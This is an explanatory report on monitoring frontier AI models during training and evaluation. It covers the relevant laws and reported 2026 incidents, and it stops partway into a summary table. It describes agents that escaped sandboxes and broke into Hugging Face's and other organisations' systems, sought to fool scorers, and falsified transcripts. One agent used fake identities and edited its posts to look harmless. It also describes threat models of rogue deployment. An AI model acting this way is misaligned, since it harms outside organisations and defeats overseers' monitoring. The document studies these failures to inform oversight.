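# Monitoring frontier AI models during training and evaluation: the reasons for it and the laws proposed

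## What does it mean to monitor a model before its release?

Pre-release monitoring means recording and reviewing what an AI model does while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house, so that someone can notice and stop harmful behaviour. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which often spend weeks or months inside a company before the public can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, already monitor some of what their models do during that time. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that relate to it, and members of the US Congress have proposed more.

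OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident from July 2026 that gives an idea of what there is to watch. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, which means they used software tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing them. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no open route to the internet. From 8 July some agents got out through flaws in a supporting service, and by 13 July they had broken into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

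### From first training to release

A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In the first part of the run, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science. At this stage, the model has no tools and nothing to act on. Only the engineers running the training can reach it, and perhaps someone at the computing provider if the developer rents its chips.

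The main worry at this stage is theft. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and anyone who has one can run it. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has stressed that theft is hard to undo. A company can end customers' misuse of a model by withdrawing it, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a thief can still take the weights after all training and use have stopped. Keeping track of the checkpoints also takes work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, staff had reported all work with the model family shut down by 23 July, but they then found one more checkpoint and shut it down on 29 July.

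Reinforcement learning comes next, and this is when a model starts to act. It attempts tasks, often with tools, and the developer's software adjusts its weights according to a score. Many models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's sandboxes offered a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, though some tasks had no internet access. The packages came through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted and that could go online to fetch them. An agent could therefore reach beyond its sandbox to whatever the sandbox could connect to. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given an office task unrelated to hacking, which was to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive. It could not open the files, so it tried to attack Artifactory to get at them, but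 failed.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack. Developers alternate between training and testing, so they run these evaluations repeatedly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which specify when evaluations happen, typically during training as well as before and after release. During evaluation, the developer may also give some outside testers access to the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR had three weeks of access to OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release.

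Before a model's release, employees often use it for their own work, which is called internal use or internal deployment. Delaney and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was in internal use for roughly six months. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A model probably has its widest access to computer systems during internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that a public chatbot cannot run code on its maker's servers, whereas an internal research system may read the company's code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request.

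Researchers disagree about what counts as "internal deployment". Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems available only inside the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes a publicly available model that also generates training data or maintains core infrastructure in-house. They define the term by the task the model performs. For monitoring, the wider definition is more useful, because the same weights can run inside the company with fewer restrictions and far more access than any customer gets.

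Release makes the model available to people outside the developer. The developer can log what they do with the model if they use it through an interface, but not if they download the weights. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors may then notice problems and point them out. Kwon and Casper observe that before release, outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them.

### Testing, monitoring and reporting

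Policy debates often run these three together, and the July case shows why that is a mistake.

Testing measures what a model can do and produces a score. In ExploitGym, an agent scores by exploiting a flaw in a program and retrieving a hidden answer, called the "flag". OpenAI found afterwards that most of the agents already had the right flag, because they could work it out from code on the internet, and that its grading software did not check how they had got it. The score did not show whether an agent had solved the task honestly or stolen the answer, or whether it had made contact with somebody else's computer.

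To catch that contact, someone has to monitor the run, which means keeping a record of network traffic, commands and chains of thought, having a person or program review it, and being willing to stop the run. On 27 June, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged agents sweeping the research network for open ports. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked Artifactory offline, a second alert led OpenAI to take the service down and close some of the holes. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The company stopped the ExploitGym runs only after a third alert on 19 July, almost a week after the Hugging Face break-in. The first alert had come more than three weeks earlier, so better detection would not have fixed the delay on its own.

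Reporting means telling someone outside the company. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about a flaw in its software. It told Hugging Face about the agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion. It told the public on 21 July. A company could make any one of these disclosures without the others.

METR treats earlier testing, better internal monitoring, and disclosure with protection for whistleblowers as separate remedies, but they depend on one another. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that monitors its runs poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

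### Who does the watching

Only the developer sees a run as it happens, unless it invites someone in. An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Something close to this happened after the July incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were reconstructing events that had happened weeks earlier. Another METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. This was a valuable test of the monitoring system, but Rein was not monitoring the agents himself.

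Governments are less directly involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to test, and the officials found ways around them. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and its information about a model in training or testing comes mainly from the developer. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the US regulator has inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

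If an agent in a cyber test contacts an outside computer, the developer's software may raise an alert within minutes. An embedded evaluator could read the logs if the developer kept them and the contract allows it. A state agency would most likely learn of the contact from the developer or from the owner of the outside computer.

### Why a test is itself a period of exposure

If a model refuses to attempt a cyberattack, testers cannot learn whether it could carry one out, so they often remove its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that its products use against high-risk cyber activity. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies need results from before they add safety measures and results that show whether the measures work, and criticizes most companies for reporting only one or the other. Testers also have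 to give the model good tools, or they will underestimate it. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a commitment of this kind.

This leaves a model at its most capable and least restrained, on a network that belongs to its developer. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, protections that were missing during the incident. The figure is OpenAI's own, from an evaluation it built after the incident, but even a much smaller effect would mean that the test conditions added considerably to the danger. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) likewise concluded from the breach that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing.

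An AI model can cause harm before its release, so the usual comparison with crash tests for cars does not hold. A car in a test hall endangers nobody on the road, and most of its risk begins when it is sold. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms and wants developers to keep doing it, but objects that such testing does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or an employee who misuses one in-house. Testing a model with its safeguards on would be safer but would not show what it can do without them, so the protection has to come from the sandbox and from whoever is watching it.

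### The compute threshold and the word "deployment"

Lawmakers need to define which models a law covers. SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take about twelve days. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving work from one stage to another.

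A threshold based on computing power is attractive because a company can know in advance how much it will use. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. A developer's duties can therefore begin before the model is finished. The definition of the model itself is in the past tense, though, which leaves some room to argue about whether a checkpoint from early in a training run counts.

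The threshold is a crude measure of danger because developers can train a small model on a large model's outputs and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

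SB 53's most visible duty, a public transparency report on each new model, applies when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside group mainly for evaluation does not count, nor does any amount of use by the developer's own staff. This wording follows product law, where duties usually begin when a product goes on the market, so the law needs separate clauses to cover anything that happens before release.

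Several provisions of California's SB 53 apply before a model is released. The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a set of written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition covers development, storage and use as well as deployment. Delaney and colleagues read New York's RAISE Act as having substantially the same text. Congress could preempt both state laws, meaning it could displace them with a federal one. EU law is less settled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's main AI law applies to internal use at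 all.

California's scheme does not clearly cover an agent that contacts an outside computer during a test and hurts nobody. The developer has not deployed the model, so it does not have to publish a transparency report. Theft of weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone is killed or injured. Another category, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, involves something much larger. The remaining category covers models that use deception to get round their developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and only where the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether a break-out like July's would qualify.

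## How could a model cause severe harm before the public can use it?

METR argued in January 2025 that AI companies and outside testers, including METR itself, relied too heavily on tests just before release. The argument is that a model's dangerous abilities exist as soon as its weights do, and some of the harm they could cause requires no outside user, so tests just before release come after the danger has begun. On this view, a developer that monitors the model during training and evaluation can catch some of the harm in time. Bills now before the US Congress rest on similar reasoning.

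METR accepts that testing just before sale makes sense for ordinary products such as cars, toys and medical devices, because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, so METR prefers to compare its development to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers and developers have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. METR also objects on moral grounds that companies often announce a model only when they release it, and until then expose the public to a risk it does not know about and has not agreed to.

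*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, also uses pathogens as an example, along with chemicals and pesticides, which face rules before they reach the market. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI companies to biology laboratories, where a pathogen can leak if staff do not monitor conditions such as air pressure. A commenter replied that test aircraft would be a closer match, because engineers can check the parts indoors but eventually have to fly the whole plane, which may then damage whatever is around it. That describes an agent in a test fairly well, but a plane crash ends, while stolen weights or an escaped model could go on causing harm. The post uses the pathogen comparison partly because a breach of containment may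 be irreparable. That comparison is also imperfect, since a laboratory usually knows which organisms are dangerous before it starts work, whereas a developer has to train a model to find out for certain what it can do.

### Dangerous abilities exist once the weights do

A model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips and gives the model a prompt. For many kinds of harm, they also have to connect it to tools. These steps cost very little compared with training, which is already done by the time anyone has the weights.

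OpenAI accepts in its own rules that a model could cause severe harm before its public release. Its Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous abilities, with "Critical" as the top level. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company wrote that models at that level, or on course to reach it, need extra safeguards during development "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". It had no such model at the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

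According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic did not plan to sell Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, which would help people attack major operating systems and browsers. Restricting sales did not remove those abilities from the copy that Anthropic's own staff had been using since February.

Early in a training run, a model can barely write a sentence and is too weak to do any of this, but that changes sooner than one might expect because each generation uses much more computation than the last. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite growth in training computation of four to five times a year. A run with four times the computation of last year's model reaches that model's total when it is a quarter done. That checkpoint would probably be weaker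 than last year's finished model, which also went through reinforcement learning, but a thief could do some of the remaining training.

The developer may also not know when a checkpoint has become dangerous. METR wants companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle. A developer can reasonably take lighter precautions early in a run only if it tests often enough to notice when they no longer suffice.

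### Some harms need no outside user

METR describes three ways a model could cause severe harm before the public can use it: someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it acts on goals that nobody intended.

Thieves may want a model's weights or the secrets of how the company trained it. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, point out that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them a target for hostile states, among others. They think the industry's current security is probably insufficient against such attackers. Thieves who have the weights can train away the safety measures and use the model without any of the developer's controls.

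METR concludes that training a model is harder to reverse than releasing it, because a thief can still take the weights after all use has stopped. The developer could delete every copy, but it would lose all the money it spent on the training run. METR's comparison assumes that the developer keeps the weights private when it releases the model. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot get them back.

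Models can also be stolen after release. Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. The case for guarding weights therefore applies for as long as a model exists. But a thief stands to gain more before release, because nobody outside the company has anything as good and nobody has prepared for it.

Employees may misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, according to METR, which doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Delaney and colleagues say such misuse could lead to bioweapons development or large-scale cyberattacks, and that an employee may be working with a foreign government or a criminal organisation. Some staff can also use "helpful-only" versions of models. Anthropic, for example, tested how much a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview helped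 people with virology protocols. The concern rests on how much damage one person could do. It is hard to say how likely this is, because METR's essay does not give a case of an employee using a model to cause serious harm.

The danger specific to AI is that a model may act on its own. An agent used inside a company could sabotage AI research, copy its weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. METR adds that agents could misbehave even during training. This was a forecast in early 2025, and a year later Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk.

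METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether these companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at means (what the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). METR thought the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't protect it well against security and monitoring measures. It expected them to become substantially better at this within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which harmed an outside company but fell far short of what California's law counts as catastrophic.

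### When the model works on AI research

*AI Behind Closed Doors* sets aside theft and insider misuse and focuses on models that help build other models. A company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and check results. The next model arrives sooner and does this work better, so the company gives it more of the work. The gains compound, and in the primer's worked example a threefold gain grows to a ninefold one.

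Stix and colleagues worry that people could lose control of this process. A model with unintended goals could pass them on to its successor. According to Delaney and colleagues, it could do this by poisoning the training data it produces, tampering with reinforcement learning tasks, corrupting the training code or rigging the AI systems that do the scoring. As the process speeds up, staff have less time to review each change, and a fault they miss could carry over from one generation to the next.

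The other danger described in the primer, an extreme concentration of power, does not require the model to misbehave. A company that speeds up its own research in private could gain an enormous lead, and the few people in charge could gain a great deal of power before anyone outside found out. The company's own monitoring would do little to prevent this, because the same people would control the monitoring.

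Apollo Research's follow-up, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (December 2025), still held that autonomous AI research is one of the most consequential uses a company can make of its models. Developers say their models do not yet do this. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems independently develop one generation after another, was not happening, although AI was already accelerating parts of its research. People are still involved in developing each generation, so the primer's worst outcomes remain forecasts. The weaker claim, that companies give internal models access to the systems that produce the next model, is already true.

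### Tests just before release come late

If a model can cause harm when it is stolen or used internally, testing it just before release is too late to prevent that harm. METR asks companies to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use.

Companies may never release some models to the public. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers were asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, partly because competitors could otherwise copy the large model in the same way. The expectations of 20 people are weak evidence of what companies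 will do, but a rule that applied only on release would not cover a model kept internal, however dangerous it was.

Developers have partly addressed METR's complaint. Most of the policies METR compared in 2025 already provided for some evaluations during training. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment check, which tests how far the model behaves as its developers intend, before wider use inside the company.

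But earlier tests also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Staff noticed because they had limited and monitored its use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added safeguards before restoring limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is one company's account of its own system, but the conclusion is more believable because it is awkward for a developer to publish.

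A different reply, in the mid-2026 post *Beware delaying public deployment* on the AI Futures notes blog, accepts that internal use is dangerous and argues that release tests can make matters worse. It argues that if tests delay only the public release, the company keeps using its best model and the gap between internal and public AI widens. Society then has less time to react, outside safety researchers have to study weaker models, and power concentrates in the company. The author thinks it would have been best to release Mythos Preview soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

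The post recommends against delaying a release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. It proposes that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, which would reverse the usual order. The author calls the recommendation tentative and concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. METR and the AI Futures author both want developers to act well before release, so they disagree less than the post's title suggests. The post is mainly useful as a warning about laws that impose duties at release but not before.

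### What monitoring could catch

Monitoring a model's behaviour does almost nothing to prevent ordinary theft of its weights. Someone who copies a checkpoint from a server never has to prompt the model, so a record of what the model wrote and did would show nothing unusual. Gomez and colleagues note that controls on the model itself offer no protection against weight theft. A developer instead has to limit who can reach the files and watch its network for large transfers. METR recommends better security against theft, and better monitoring and other controls against rogue employees and agents. Theft is therefore a poor reason for a law on monitoring models, except where a model copies out its own weights.

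Monitoring is more useful against employees who want a model's help with an attack, because they have to ask for it and the developer can log the request. But an employee with enough access may be able to turn off the logging or use a copy of the model elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to also report on staff vetting and access controls, including how many people have each level of access.

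An agent acting on its own is the easiest case to monitor, because it affects the world through commands, network requests and text that somebody reads or another program uses, all of which the developer can record. Noticing harmful behaviour in the record is harder, especially if the agent spreads it over many steps that look harmless one by one.

How quickly staff must notice harm depends on how soon it becomes permanent. If a model plants a fault in some training data, staff who find it a month later may still be able to remove it and train the next model again. If the weights leave the company, staff can't undo the harm. Even a small leak can be permanent. OpenAI's long-running model posted a new training method on a public site, and although staff quickly closed the post, outsiders had already seen the method and later used it. The LessWrong post recommends that companies at least log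 all internal use and review it afterwards, and eventually run systems that can intervene immediately in the most urgent cases. Reviewing logs afterwards may be enough to catch slow sabotage, but stopping an escape requires a system that can intervene while the agent is running.

### Text-only training and connected training

How much there is to monitor depends on what the model's output can affect. In pre-training on text, software compares the model's predictions with the text that actually comes next and adjusts the weights. Nobody runs the predictions as code or sends them anywhere. Live monitoring of behaviour would achieve very little at this stage, so a developer does better to secure the checkpoints and test them periodically. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is similar if a program only compares the final answer with the correct one.

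The risk increases when the developer lets the model run code, because the code runs on a real computer that may have flaws and connections to other systems. If that computer can reach the internet, even through another service, a mistake or an attack can affect people outside the developer's organization.

OpenAI used a similar dividing line after the July incident. In its research clusters, it paused runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It had already focused its monitoring on internal use and reinforcement learning of frontier models, because these can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. But it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

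Even without tools, a model is useful to a malicious employee, who may only want written instructions. But that danger arises when people can query a checkpoint, and the developer can log those sessions without monitoring every step of pre-training. A duty to monitor all of training would therefore make developers spend money on stages where monitoring would find little. The duty would target the danger better if it depended on the model's access to code, tools and networks.

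### Would strong containment make monitoring unnecessary?

If a sandbox is sealed, an agent inside it can misbehave without hurting anyone outside. Containment also doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem and reacting. So for a short test on a computer with no network connection and nothing valuable on it, a developer could reasonably wait until afterwards to read the logs.

Developers seldom want their models sealed off. Agents in training often need to install software, and Delaney and colleagues point out that a model for automating AI research needs extensive access to the company's code, training systems and computing power. Each connection gives the model a possible way out of the sandbox. The model's work also has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and sabotaged code would leave by the same approved route as good code. The sandbox wouldn't stop it, so somebody has to examine what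 the model produced and how.

Sandboxes have flaws, and models are getting better at finding them. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox in a case where earlier models had given up. A developer that does not monitor its sandboxes may not learn of such a flaw until a model has used it to harm someone and the victim reports it.

Better sandboxes make it less likely that an agent will escape. They also make monitoring more useful, because an agent that has to get through several barriers leaves more traces and gives staff more time to respond. OpenAI has designed new network controls so that breaking into a single service should not be enough to give an agent unauthorised access to the internet. It kept its monitoring in place when it strengthened the sandboxes, and it treats monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another.

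How much monitoring a developer needs depends on how well it contains its models. An agent without access to a network or company systems needs much less supervision than one that can edit the company's training code. Developers have to rely mainly on containment to prevent harm that is both fast and permanent, such as a model sending its weights to an outside server, because the transfer could finish before anyone reads the alert.

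## What have models done during training and evaluation?

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of at least four organisations unconnected to the tests, and other agents tried to trick members of the public into running malicious code. None of these cases came near the thresholds for deaths or damage in California's law. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests, which chose what to publish. The July attack on Hugging Face is the best documented, because the company published its own account and outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

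### The July attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, an agent has to get each flag by exploiting one particular flaw and no other. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw does not lead to the flag. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that this affects 30 to 40% of the target programs. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were not solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, but OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

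Each agent was supposed to work alone. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message on Artifactory, the service that supplied the agents with software, asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments.

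Agents had set up a similar message board in May. OpenAI erased it when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, but the research model had been in training while the old board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised collaboration, which probably made the model more likely to think of it during the test, even though the old messages had been deleted.

On 10 July, an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents stopped working on their own projects to join it. That afternoon, they began running commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker, a unit that processes users' datasets, to having administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters.

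In all, the agents ran commands on 41 workers, took credentials for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's source code, but the change never reached the company's products. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did nothing to stop it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them but could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

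### What the agents were after

METR's investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents had the right flags within hours, but they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and believed that the program would also read their transcripts and fail them if they had got the flag in the wrong way. Early reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets.

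OpenAI's grader had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those flags. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, still describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online. METR's account is more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the flags continued for days.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the other agents on the board. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the intrusion, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can knowingly break into a company without wanting to damage it.

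Many agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in small tests, making the transcript show one command when the computer had run another. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, although those transcripts still showed the steps an agent took to set up the deception. Both organisations found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and found little sign that they were trying to fool people. For monitoring, the ability matters more than the motive, because an altered transcript could still mislead a person reviewing it.

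METR's investigation had several weaknesses. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR said that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying and made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts, so their counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but their account of what the agents were thinking is less certain.

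### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

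On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that the intruder was its own AI. On 19 July, an alert from a separate incident led OpenAI to discover this. In that incident, agents running on another unreleased model had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research computing and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

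While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI's monitoring had detected the later incident, and the two companies then connected it to the earlier one by comparing their findings. If Hugging Face had not investigated the break-in so thoroughly, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

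Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had also missed some earlier signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert also learned of the board, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what it was or why it mattered.

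### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

All six runs took place in or through test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the machines were online. The three models involved behaved differently:

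- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
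- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the first signs on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident, these breaches might well have gone unnoticed.

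### The UK government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same week. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. This was not an escape, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

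In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people files and messages meant to get them to run malicious code, and it left public notes offering to work with other agents. Some of those agents later used the accounts and files it had left behind.

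GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. In one, according to OpenAI, the model exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. AISI likewise found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but thought that several had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

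AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when a general monitoring tool flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified three incidents of its own, one involving the same model. Anthropic made those incidents public on 30 July. An earlier warning might have led AISI to watch its tests more closely, although Anthropic may have told AISI something privately.

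### Other cases at OpenAI

The May message board began in training runs. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, an agent in the same experiment used somebody else's Hugging Face credential, which was already public, to look for the file. On 26 May, agents in another research project used six more such credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to the internet there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Its technical report calls the work a "research workload", which could mean training or testing.

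After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of runs and found more cases in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it accessed the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp through an interface that could not set one, so it gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time that way. Both agents received a positive score, which made the model more likely to do such things again.

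In September, Fortune (2026) reported another case in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site as a message board and shared tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI considered this similar to incidents it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for when to report such behaviour.

OpenAI has also described failures during internal use, including one in which the long-running model posted a training method on a public site. OpenAI published its account of that model on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

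### How long it took to notice

The table gives the delay between each event and the moment when the developer, or AISI in its own case, noticed it.

| Stage | What happened | When | When the developer or tester noticed | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An OpenAI agent tried to attack an internal service to finish a spreadsheet | 8 May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
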